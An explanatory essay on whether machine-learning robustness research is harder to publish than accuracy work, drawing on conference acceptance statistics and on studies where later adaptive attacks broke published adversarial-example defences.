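# Why robustness research can be harder to publish than accuracy gains in machine learning

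## What accuracy and robustness are, and how papers get accepted

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples. A model that labels photographs is trained on many thousands of photographs that people have already labelled, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Researchers usually judge the model by its accuracy on a standard test. Robustness is how well the model's performance holds up when an attacker alters the inputs, or when the inputs come from different conditions than the training data. Many researchers say that work on robustness is harder to publish than work that raises accuracy.

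### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model gets right. To measure it, researchers typically split one collection of labelled examples at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other. Write f for the model, x₁ to xₙ for the test inputs and y₁ to yₙ for their correct labels. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

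where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula counts the right answers and divides by the number of questions.

Because the split is random, the test examples differ from the training examples only by chance. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how the model will do on further examples from the same source, but not on examples from other sources. A model trained on daylight photographs of one city may score 95% on more of them and do far worse on photographs taken at night. This can happen even when the testing was done correctly, because the new data no longer resemble the training data.

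The meaning of "robustness" is less settled. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey that summarises 380 papers, found the notion "ill-defined", and subfields use the word differently. Some authors use it to mean that a model tolerates errors in its own internal numbers. But most of the literature is about changes to the model's inputs, and this work has two branches.

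One branch of robustness research deals with attackers and centers on the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The other deals with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, with no attacker involved. For example, poor light can add noise to a photograph. Tocchetti and colleagues give an example of each from Tesla's cars. Stickers on the ground misled the company's Autopilot, which illustrates the first branch, and its Full Self-Driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which illustrates the second.

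Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift by computing ordinary accuracy on a second test set collected under different conditions, such as at night, at another hospital or with another camera. Robustness to an attacker is harder to define, because the attacker may choose the input after studying the model. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker can see the whole model, black-box if the attacker can only send it inputs and see its outputs, and grey-box if the attacker's access is somewhere in between. It is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

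The permitted change is usually measured as a distance, and Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common ones. L₀ counts how many pixels differ. L₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as long lists of numbers. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The choice greatly affects what an attacker can do. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an attacker with a limit of 8 in L∞ can change every pixel by up to 8 levels, while an attacker with a limit of 8 in L₀ can change only eight pixels, but by any amount.

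Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. With δ for the change and ε for the limit on its size,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

For each example, the minimum is 1 if the model answers correctly under every permitted change and 0 otherwise. The formula averages these worst-case scores over the test set.

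Suppose a model labels nine of ten images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. For five of those nine, some change within the limit makes the model answer wrongly, while no permitted change does so for the other four. The tenth image also counts as wrong under attack, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. Robust accuracy is therefore four out of ten, or 40%.

Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same examples, and it can only stay level or fall as ε grows. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without its threat model, and two papers that use different limits measure different things.

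A defence is a method meant to make a model resist adversarial examples or other attacks. Suppose a defence blurs each image slightly before the model processes it. If an attacker who doesn't know about the blurring adds a fine pattern of noise, the blur removes it and the defence appears to work very well. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In this case, the attacker would design a pattern that survives blurring, which may reduce robust accuracy to zero within the same ε. Nobody can try every permitted change, so robust accuracy measured with a weak attack is too high. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer, avoids this error where a proof is available.

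### How conferences choose papers

In most academic fields, researchers publish in journals. In computer science, they publish at a conference and only sometimes write a journal version afterwards, according to Communications of the ACM's *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*. The leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which are each held once a year.

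The computer scientist Boaz Barak defended this arrangement in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argued that a fixed deadline lets organisers line up reviewers in advance, whereas a journal editor has to chase them for each paper. Committee members can also compare a whole batch of papers, and the committee usually changes at every meeting, so no permanent board of senior people can keep out work it dislikes. But Barak also thought that journals are better at verifying that a paper is correct and complete, while conferences are better at picking out work of broad interest. This division suits robustness research poorly, because a defence that works and a defence that nobody has attacked properly can look the same in a quick review.

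Citation counts do not settle whether conferences deserve their standing. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) describes studies with conflicting results. Rahm and Thor found in 2005 that two database conferences had more citation impact than three journals, while Franceschet, using a different citation index, found in 2010 that journals had more. A conference can also make a paper more visible, which is why NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 papers already accepted by journals a place at its December meeting.

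NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML (2026) lists 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances, about 27%. ICLR submissions rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). For 2027, ICLR has capped each author at 20 papers, though it says it does not consider 20 a reasonable number.

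The 2026 figures from ICLR also show how much an acceptance rate depends on its denominator. Of the 19,525 valid submissions, authors withdrew 5,042 and the organisers rejected 779 without review for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 5,355 were accepted. The chairs report an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is the share of all valid submissions, but the rate among papers that received a decision was 38.9%. Some authors withdraw because of bad reviews, and those withdrawals are effectively rejections. A comparison of acceptance rates between topics has to use the same denominator for both.

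ICLR's guide for senior area chairs describes the planned review process for the 2026 conference. Authors submitted papers in late September. Each paper went to an area chair, a researcher who handles a group of submissions without knowing who wrote them. The conference assigned three reviewers automatically, and the area chair added a fourth. Reviewers had three weeks to write their reviews, which authors saw in mid-November. During about three weeks of discussion, authors could answer objections and revise the paper, and reviewers could change their ratings. The area chair then weighed the reviews and discussion in a meta-review that recommended acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs, each responsible for about fifteen area chairs, made standards more consistent and discussed borderline papers. The program chairs, who run the process, helped decide the hardest cases. Decisions were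 due in late January.

(The 2026 round did not go entirely to plan. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers, and ICLR reset the ratings to their state before the discussion and moved every paper to a new area chair.)

The other two conferences work similarly. ICML tells its area chairs to judge by the content of the reviews, not just the average scores. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes area chairs as in many senses the most essential people in putting the programme together.

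The written review criteria at NeurIPS and ICLR do not count against robustness work. NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. It has a separate category for negative results, which are findings that a method does not work or does not beat existing ones, but sets a high bar for their significance and surprise. ICLR asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community. It also tells them not to reject a paper solely because it falls short of the state of the art, the best published score so far on a benchmark (a shared dataset and scoring rule for comparing methods). Reviewers may not always apply these criteria as written.

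Reviewers disagree with one another. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had 10% of the submissions reviewed twice. The two outcomes matched for roughly 74% of these papers, as Barak recounts in Communications of the ACM, but agreement on the accepted papers was only 50%. About a quarter of submissions were accepted, so random selection would have produced about 25% agreement on those. This suggests that acceptance depended partly on the reviewers' judgement but also heavily on luck.

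Luck seems to matter more in paper acceptance than it used to. Arbuzov and Bei (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated ICLR's decisions from each year's first-round ratings. They looked at papers that would place in the best 10% if a large number of reviewers scored them separately. The simulated chance of rejection for these papers doubled, from about one in eight at the 2023 conference to about one in four for 2027. Because the simulation judges papers by the opinion of many reviewers, it can't detect a bias that most reviewers share. Random variation in reviews affects accuracy and robustness papers alike, so one author's account of having a good robustness paper rejected is weak evidence of bias against the topic, which would only show across many papers.

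Acceptance matters so much because, as Arbuzov and Bei point out, the people who decide on jobs, grants and promotions treat a place at ICLR as a sign of a paper's quality, though it has become a weaker sign. The venue may affect citations too. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched papers from general machine learning conferences with the most similar papers from language-processing conferences in the same year, and found that the papers from general conferences earned about 75% more citations. Differences in quality between the matched papers may explain part of the gap.

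A rejection mainly delays publication. Under the planned 2026 calendars, an author rejected by ICLR on January 22 had six days to submit the paper to ICML and would then wait until April 30 for a decision. A student with a few years of funding has time for only a limited number of these rounds.

### What "harder to publish" can mean

The complaint covers four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

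- Researchers write fewer robustness papers. They may avoid the subject because it costs more or looks risky, and a count of papers by topic would show the shortfall, though not the reason for it.
- Conferences accept a smaller share of the robustness papers they receive. Testing this requires the rejected papers as well as the published ones.
- Robustness papers earn their authors less credit once they are in print, whether in citations, prizes or jobs.
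- The robustness results that do appear are less reliable, because later and stronger attacks overturn them. Here the difficulty lies in publishing something true. A careful author who reports 40% has to compete with a careless one who reports 70%.

Robustness papers can be rarer than accuracy papers and still be more likely to be accepted. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers on accuracy and accepts 270 (27%), and receives 100 on robustness and accepts 35 (35%). The higher acceptance rate for robustness would not prove that reviewers favor the subject, because authors who expect harsh reviews may submit only their best work.

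Researchers explain the imbalance, or dispute it, in six main ways:

- Robustness is too hard to measure, so a reviewer can always ask whether a stronger attack or a different test set would have undone the result.
- Benchmark competition rewards whatever raises one score, and the score is usually clean accuracy.
- Hurried reviewing and short career deadlines favour quick, clear gains over slow and careful testing.
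- Robustness is costly in itself, since making a model robust can take more data and computing power and can lower its clean accuracy.
- Higher accuracy brings robustness with it, so that separate work on robustness is less necessary than its advocates think.
- Robustness papers are plentiful already, but too many of them study attacks that no real attacker would bother with.

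## How many robustness papers exist and how often they are accepted

Publication records can directly test two parts of the complaint, that researchers write few robustness papers and that conferences reject an unusually large share of them. For work on attackers, the records give little support to either claim. The records for work on distribution shift are much more limited.

### How many papers there are

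Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples from arXiv, a public website where researchers often post work before any conference has reviewed it. Carlini (2018) described the list as unfiltered, so inclusion did not indicate quality. The list held more than 1,000 papers in November 2019 and 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025. The last figure comes from *New pages*, a Waseda University announcement that a research group there would continue the list.

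The Waseda group trained a simple classifier on Carlini's entries and runs it every week on new arXiv papers. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 100% based on its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The group lists every paper that scores at least 40%. Between September 15, 2025 and September 1, 2026, it listed 2,806 papers, or roughly 240 a month. Carlini's list had grown by at most about 180 a month since late 2019.

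Some of that increase may come from the classifier's mistakes. On papers it had not seen, it reached an AUC of 0.998, which means that if you pick one paper from Carlini's list and one from outside it at random, it scores the listed one higher 99.8% of the time. That is very good, but AUC doesn't measure how many mistakes the classifier makes at a cut-off of 40%. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated paper in a thousand, 300,000 unrelated papers would add 300 false entries. The cut-off also lets in papers that are more likely to be off the topic than on it, such as one with a score of 45%, if the scores work as probabilities.

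The entries for August 2026 include a study on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil (71%) and one on firewalls that spot attacks on databases (73%). Neither is obviously about adversarial examples. Many other entries concern jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a chatbot reads) or backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data). Whether these belong on the list depends on how broadly one defines an adversarial example. The number of papers about slightly altered images is well below 2,806. The classifier can also miss papers that use newer vocabulary than Carlini's entries. Both lists leave out distribution shift.

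Conference submissions better show robustness's share of the field. ICLR, unlike most large conferences, makes its rejected papers public. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) covers all 24,445 usable submissions from 2017 to 2024 and sorts just over half of them into 45 classes by their author-chosen keywords. The adversarial class had 870 papers. Only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, had more (1,266). Another 275 papers were in a class for out-of-distribution work, which covers distribution shift, and 175 were in a class labelled "robustness". Together, the three classes make up about 10% of the classified papers, or 5% of all submissions.

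The figures for distribution shift are probably too low. González-Márquez and Kobak assigned each paper to its rarer keywords first, so a paper with the keywords "robustness" and "pruning" could end up under pruning. Authors used the keyword "robustness" 411 times, but the robustness class contains only 175 papers. Domain adaptation and domain generalisation, which are both about making a model work on data from a new source, were classed as transfer learning.

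Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used a version of the same dataset that runs to 2025 and has 36,113 papers. Huang's software grouped the papers by the meaning of their titles and abstracts instead of by keywords. Adversarial robustness was the third largest of 113 topics, with 1,000 papers, or 2.8% of submissions. It is therefore one of the larger subjects at ICLR under both sorting methods. It may be past its peak, since González-Márquez and Kobak observed that adversarial examples had lost popularity by 2024. The number of papers can still rise while the share falls, because ICLR grew from 489 submissions in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025.

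People who think the field neglects robustness sometimes cite a much smaller number. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and estimated that about 2% concerned safety. A newer LessWrong analysis, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used an automatic classifier on papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It found 2,328 safety papers, with adversarial robustness as the third-largest subfield. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (counting only ICLR and ICML for 2026). The 2021 share was 0.7%, about a third of Hendrycks's estimate for NeurIPS alone. The three conferences have similar shares, so most of that difference probably comes from different definitions of safety.

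Carlini's 13,697 papers and Hendrycks's 2% do not conflict, because Carlini's figure is a total over many years that includes papers no conference accepted, while Hendrycks's is a share of one year's accepted papers at one conference. "Safety" and "adversarial examples" also overlap only in part, since a paper on fooling a face recognition system might count as security or computer vision instead. The overlap seems small in the LessWrong analysis, whose classifier very likely left out many papers on adversarial examples. ICLR accepted about 31% of its submissions between 2017 and 2024, and at that rate it would have accepted roughly 270 of the 870 adversarial papers. Yet the LessWrong analysis found only 585 safety papers of any kind at all three conferences from 2019 to 2024.

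A broad enough definition makes the count very large. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024. According to its *AI safety* page, these are 21% of the world total, which would therefore be about 56,000 articles. A count of safety papers is thus a poor estimate of the number of robustness papers.

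### How often conferences accept them

A topic's acceptance rate can be fairly compared with the conference average only if both count withdrawn papers the same way. Paper Copilot's *ICLR Statistics* explains that the website, which tracks conference reviewing, includes withdrawn papers and papers rejected without review in its totals. Counted this way, the acceptance rate in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* (2026) is 26.95%, close to ICLR's official rate. Huang's yearly averages evidently include withdrawn papers too, since Huang's total for 2025 is within ten papers of Paper Copilot's.

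The number of papers matters as well. If a topic has n papers and an acceptance rate of p, the margin of error is roughly

± 2 √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an acceptance rate of 27%, this formula gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way with 100 papers and 23 with 15. It treats papers as independent, which is only roughly true, but it is accurate enough to show which gaps are too small to take seriously.

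*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used a clustering algorithm to group 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 by the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords. Of the 99 clusters, some broad and some narrow, the one on black-box adversarial attacks, a robustness topic, had the highest acceptance rate, at 53.33%. The conference average was 26.5%.

An acceptance rate of 53.33% could mean eight acceptances out of fifteen papers, or sixteen out of thirty. With fifteen papers, the margin of error is about 26 points. Fifteen papers with ordinary chances would get eight or more acceptances about one time in forty, so among 99 clusters, it would not be surprising if one or two small ones did this well by luck. Luck would be a much weaker explanation with thirty papers. The study's lowest rate, 10.53% for few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples),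 also looks like it came from a small cluster, since two acceptances out of nineteen would give that rate.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues ranked the clusters by acceptance rate, starting with the highest. Adversarial machine learning as a whole ranked 31st. Reinforcement learning, ranked 20th, had a rate of 31.58%, and papers on the language model BERT, ranked 38th, had a rate of 27.27%. The rate for adversarial machine learning must therefore lie between those two, slightly above the conference average.

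An earlier year looks similar. *An early overview of ICLR2018 (part 3)*, a blog post by prlz77, lists "adversarial examples" among the most successful keywords. The conference accepted 36% of submissions that year, but only 12% of those with the keywords "classification" or "cnn" (short for convolutional neural network, a standard design for recognising images), keywords one would expect on a paper about raising accuracy. Keywords are an erratic guide, though, as the blogger noticed that papers with "convolutional neural networks" spelled out did better than those with "cnn".

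Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, sorted the ICLR 2020 submissions by topic using lists of phrases. A paper counted as "adversarial ML" if it contained a term such as "adversarial example", "adversarial training", "backdoor" or "poison". Their chart shows that acceptance rates varied widely across topics. The categories are loose, though, and 772 of the 1,605 papers that matched at least one topic matched several. A computer vision paper that tries adversarial training in one experiment would count under both topics.

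González-Márquez and Kobak's evidence covers more years. They mapped all the submissions, placing papers with similar abstracts close together, and coloured each paper by its decision. They saw no systematic differences between subfields and concluded that ICLR's decisions did not seem biased towards particular topics. Someone looking at a map of 24,000 coloured dots would probably notice if a subfield had half the usual acceptance rate, but could easily miss a gap of five points. Calculating the acceptance rate of the 870 adversarial papers in their data could reveal quite a small penalty, because the margin of error would be only about 3 points.

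Huang compared reviewers' scores with a measure of how much each paper later changed the direction of research, and ranked topics by the gap between the two. Adversarial robustness is not among the ten topics that reviewers overrated most or the ten they underrated most. Safe reinforcement learning, a related subject, is among the underrated topics, along with quantum machine learning and active learning. The measure of influence is noisy, and Huang warns that the ranks of individual papers change with the details of the calculation, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers treat adversarial work normally.

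None of these studies gives separate acceptance rates for attacks, defences and distribution shift. Wang and colleagues' top cluster consists of attack papers. The adversarial class in the ICLR dataset mixes attacks and defences. Authors used "adversarial attack" or its plural 227 times and "adversarial training", a common defence that trains a model on adversarial examples, 217 times. A high acceptance rate for attacks could therefore mask a penalty on defences. Such a penalty is plausible because a successful attack is enough to show that the attack works, while a defence has to hold up against attacks that nobody has tried yet. For distribution shift, the only evidence on acceptance is that nothing stood out on González-Márquez and Kobak's map.

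Some reported acceptance rates for recent years are much lower. *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title Achieve a 45% Acceptance Rate?*, a post on the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, summarises a keyword analysis of Paper Copilot's data. It gives acceptance rates of 16.9% for "adversarial" at ICLR 2023, and 16.3% for "security", 13.5% for "backdoor" and 10.8% for "poison" at ICLR 2026. If these figures are right, reviewers have become much harsher on the subject, or the papers have become worse.

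The post is a second-hand summary that doesn't give the number of papers behind any of these four rates, and its 2023 figures look wrong. The post ranks "large" as the third most successful keyword that year, with 31.6%, but Huang puts the average for the whole conference at 31.7%. It is hardly possible for almost every keyword to be below average, so the 2023 rates must use a different base, and the 16.9% cannot be compared with 31.7%.

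The 2026 figures are harder to dismiss. If "backdoor" had 100 papers, the margin of error would be about 7 points, and the gap to the average is 13. But the post singled out "poison" because it had the lowest rate of any keyword, which is the same selection problem as with Wang and colleagues' top cluster. Backdoor and poisoning papers also mostly concern tampering with training data, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about papers on altered inputs. The post also mentions high withdrawal rates for adversarial and security papers, which alone would lower an acceptance rate that includes withdrawn papers in the total. These figures are a reason to redo the calculation on the public ICLR records for 2025 and 2026. For now, the better-documented studies show no large penalty on adversarial work at ICLR up to 2024.

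### What acceptance rates cannot show

All of these studies compare the acceptance rate of robustness papers with the conference average. The complaint is that robustness papers are harder to publish than papers that raise accuracy, and none of the studies has a category for those. Their categories are subjects, such as graphs or language, and a paper on any of these subjects might report a higher score, a new theory or a new dataset. If ICLR accepted 45% of papers with a new best score and 20% of everything else, robustness papers could match the average and still be accepted much less often than accuracy papers.

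Differences in quality also make raw acceptance rates hard to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, studied whether an author's institution affects ICLR decisions. They note that hard-to-measure qualities such as novelty could explain a raw difference between two groups, so they looked only at 5,313 borderline submissions and matched papers with similar ratings, topics and other features. Borderline papers from high-ranking institutions did slightly worse with area chairs than their matches. Tran and colleagues, who used a simpler adjustment for reviewers' scores, had found the opposite for the ten top-ranked universities. If the result for institutions depends this much on the method, a topic's raw acceptance rate could easily be misleading.

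Someone could apply Chen and colleagues' method to robustness by matching robustness papers with accuracy papers that received the same ratings. This would show whether area chairs favour one kind over the other, but not whether reviewers do, because the ratings would already reflect any reviewer bias.

Acceptance rates also leave out papers that were never written, such as when a student drops a robustness project because it looks slow or risky. The large number of adversarial papers shows that many researchers are not put off, but it doesn't show how many papers there would be if robustness work were as quick and low-risk as other work.

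Resubmissions distort the figures too. A paper rejected three times and then accepted adds four submissions and one acceptance, a rate of 25%, even though it was eventually published. Tran and colleagues found that papers that had been online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline, many of them probably rejected elsewhere, had higher acceptance rates than newer ones. But Huang found that 71% of the 24,900 submissions ICLR had rejected never reappeared on arXiv or in another indexed venue. Some of those may have appeared under a new title, but rejection may still prevent more papers from being published than it delays. Huang's figure covers all topics, so it is unknown whether robustness papers are published after rejection more or less often than others.

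Finally, many papers on attacks and defences go to security conferences, so the ICLR figures don't include them. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that one of the main security conferences, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), accepted 211 of 1,311 valid submissions in 2025, or 16.1%. That is about half of ICLR's rate that year, even though the NDSS total leaves out papers rejected without review. Machine learning security was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers, but critical infrastructure and trustworthy computing had the highest acceptance rates. The machine learning security category is wider than robustness, but its size shows that a substantial amount of this work goes to a venue that is harder to get into. ICLR's records understate how well robustness research does if researchers prefer to send their best attack papers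 to such venues, and they miss part of the difficulty of publishing it if researchers go there because machine learning conferences have already rejected their work.

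## The view that robustness is too hard to measure

Acceptance rates don't explain why a researcher might avoid robustness or fail to convince reviewers. One explanation is that gains in robustness are so hard to measure that reviewers can reasonably doubt almost any result, whereas an author can demonstrate a gain in clean accuracy with one quick test. This explanation is strongest for defences against attackers, because later tests have overturned so many of their reported results.

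### An average and a worst case

Clean accuracy is an average, so a random sample estimates it well. If a model labels 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, the standard error of that figure is

√( 0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.22 percentage points. The true value very probably lies between 94.6% and 95.4%, and a rival model that scores 96% on a test of the same size is very probably better.

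Robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to each image, and nobody can check every change. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark, are tiny: 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may move each number by up to 8 levels in either direction, each can take up to 17 values, and the count of altered versions of one photograph has nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search for a change that fools the model, and count the images on which the search fails. On a given test set,

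measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images where a fooling change exists but the attack missed it

The last term is never negative, so any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Testing more images doesn't shrink that term. A measured robust accuracy of 50% on 10,000 images has a standard error of half a percentage point, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 50%. A failed attack gives the same score whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

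*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. The paper calls robustness a "negative goal" because researchers have to show that no attack works.

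Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, which is easy to get wrong. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to one faulty line, but critics of a defence normally have to build adversarial examples that break it, which can take much longer. Zimmermann and colleagues add that readers have few ways to spot a flawed evaluation without studying the code. A reviewer with several papers to assess in three weeks will rarely do that.

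The way researchers develop defences makes the error worse. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that a model can improve its score against a particular attack without improving in the worst case. Suppose a student tries fifty versions of a defence and keeps the one that scores best against a standard attack. That version may resist altered images better, or it may merely make that attack malfunction. Uesato and colleagues used different kinds of attack to cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

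### Re-tests of published defences

Most attacks on image models rely on the gradient, a list that gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the model's error, and how steeply. The attack takes a small step in that direction, trims the result so that it stays within the permitted limit, and repeats this up to thousands of times:

next image = trim( current image + step size × sign of the gradient )

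If the gradient is missing or misleading, the search fails, even though changes that would fool the model may be close by. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the accepted ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness to an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Of the nine defences, seven relied on such gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits set in the original papers.

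The gradients were hidden in three ways:

- Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 into the string 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the string as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- Others added randomness. One resized each image at random and padded it with blank pixels, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next.
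- A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. PixelDefend did this by "cleaning" each image before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues found a way to attack each defence. For thermometer encoding, they ran the model normally but replaced the step function with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. This averaging attack reduced the accuracy of the model with the resizing defence from 32.8% to zero, though the defence's designers had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible".

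The thermometer result also shows how far a weak attack can mislead. The original paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. The original paper's results contained a warning sign, because an attack with no access to the model cut its accuracy to 67%, and an attack with full access should do at least as well.

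After this, authors began to test their defences more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, attacked each one by hand, and broke them all. Twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed the results.

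The attacks needed no new technology. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the model's output jump and its gradient useless. The original evaluation used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and found 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

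A more troubling case is a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training, where the authors "seemed to have done everything right". The design was simple, and they had built an adaptive attack against it. But that attack tried to fool parts of the defence that it didn't need to fool. A better-targeted attack lowered the accuracy of one variant of the defence from 55% to 37%.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the later attack | Re-tested by |
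|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image) with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
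| Asymmetrical adversarial training, one variant | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

In every row, the later attack changed no pixel by more than about 8 levels out of 255. The errors range from 18 to 50 points, and readers can't tell from the original figures which errors would be large. All of the errors are far bigger than the gains of a point or two that papers on clean accuracy often report.

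Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they picked, and they broke all thirteen. But they picked the papers to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so this does not mean that all defences fail. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the published results for plain adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy under their attack. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues still named adversarial training and its variants as the only defences of this kind to have held up. So researchers can measure progress on robustness, but nobody can trust a result until other people have tried for years to break it and failed.

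The re-tests also pose a problem for the measurement view because reviewers at leading conferences had accepted all 22 of these papers. Poor measurement evidently did not prevent the defences from being published. In the short run it probably helped, since a defence tested against a weak attack gets an impressive robustness score.

The measurement problem hurts careful authors. Tramèr and colleagues note that plain adversarial training gives over 40% robust accuracy on the same kind of network and under the same perturbation limit as in the k-winners-take-all paper. An author who correctly reported 43% would have looked worse than a rival who reported 50.0% when the true figure was at most 0.16%. The problem is therefore good evidence that reliable robustness results are hard to publish, but much weaker evidence that reviewers turn robustness papers away.

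Attack papers largely avoid this measurement problem because one successful attack is enough to show a weakness. This may help explain the high acceptance rate that Wang and colleagues found for papers on black-box attacks at ICLR 2020.

### Testing the attack

When an attack may be too weak, one remedy is to test it. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so any failure means the attack is broken. A reviewer can check for signs like this in a few minutes.

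Researchers soon began to treat the absence of warning signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the five signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients, so a weak defence can still pass the checklist. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) also notes that authors can overestimate robustness even when they follow the published guidelines.

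Zimmermann and colleagues designed a more direct test, which plants a known adversarial example in the model and checks whether the attack finds it. It works as follows:

1. Take the defended model and one test image, and keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Generate slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
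4. Run the authors' original attack on the new model. The copies at the limit are adversarial examples by construction, so a competent attack should find one.

Zimmermann and colleagues also run a purely random search to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find. When they applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, the original attacks failed it for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and stronger attacks then broke the remaining two.

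That record is impressive, and authors could run the test before submitting a paper. An attack that fails the test is too weak to support the paper's claim, but one that passes may still miss adversarial examples that are better hidden than the planted ones. Unusual designs also need their own version of the test, which a reviewer would then have to judge.

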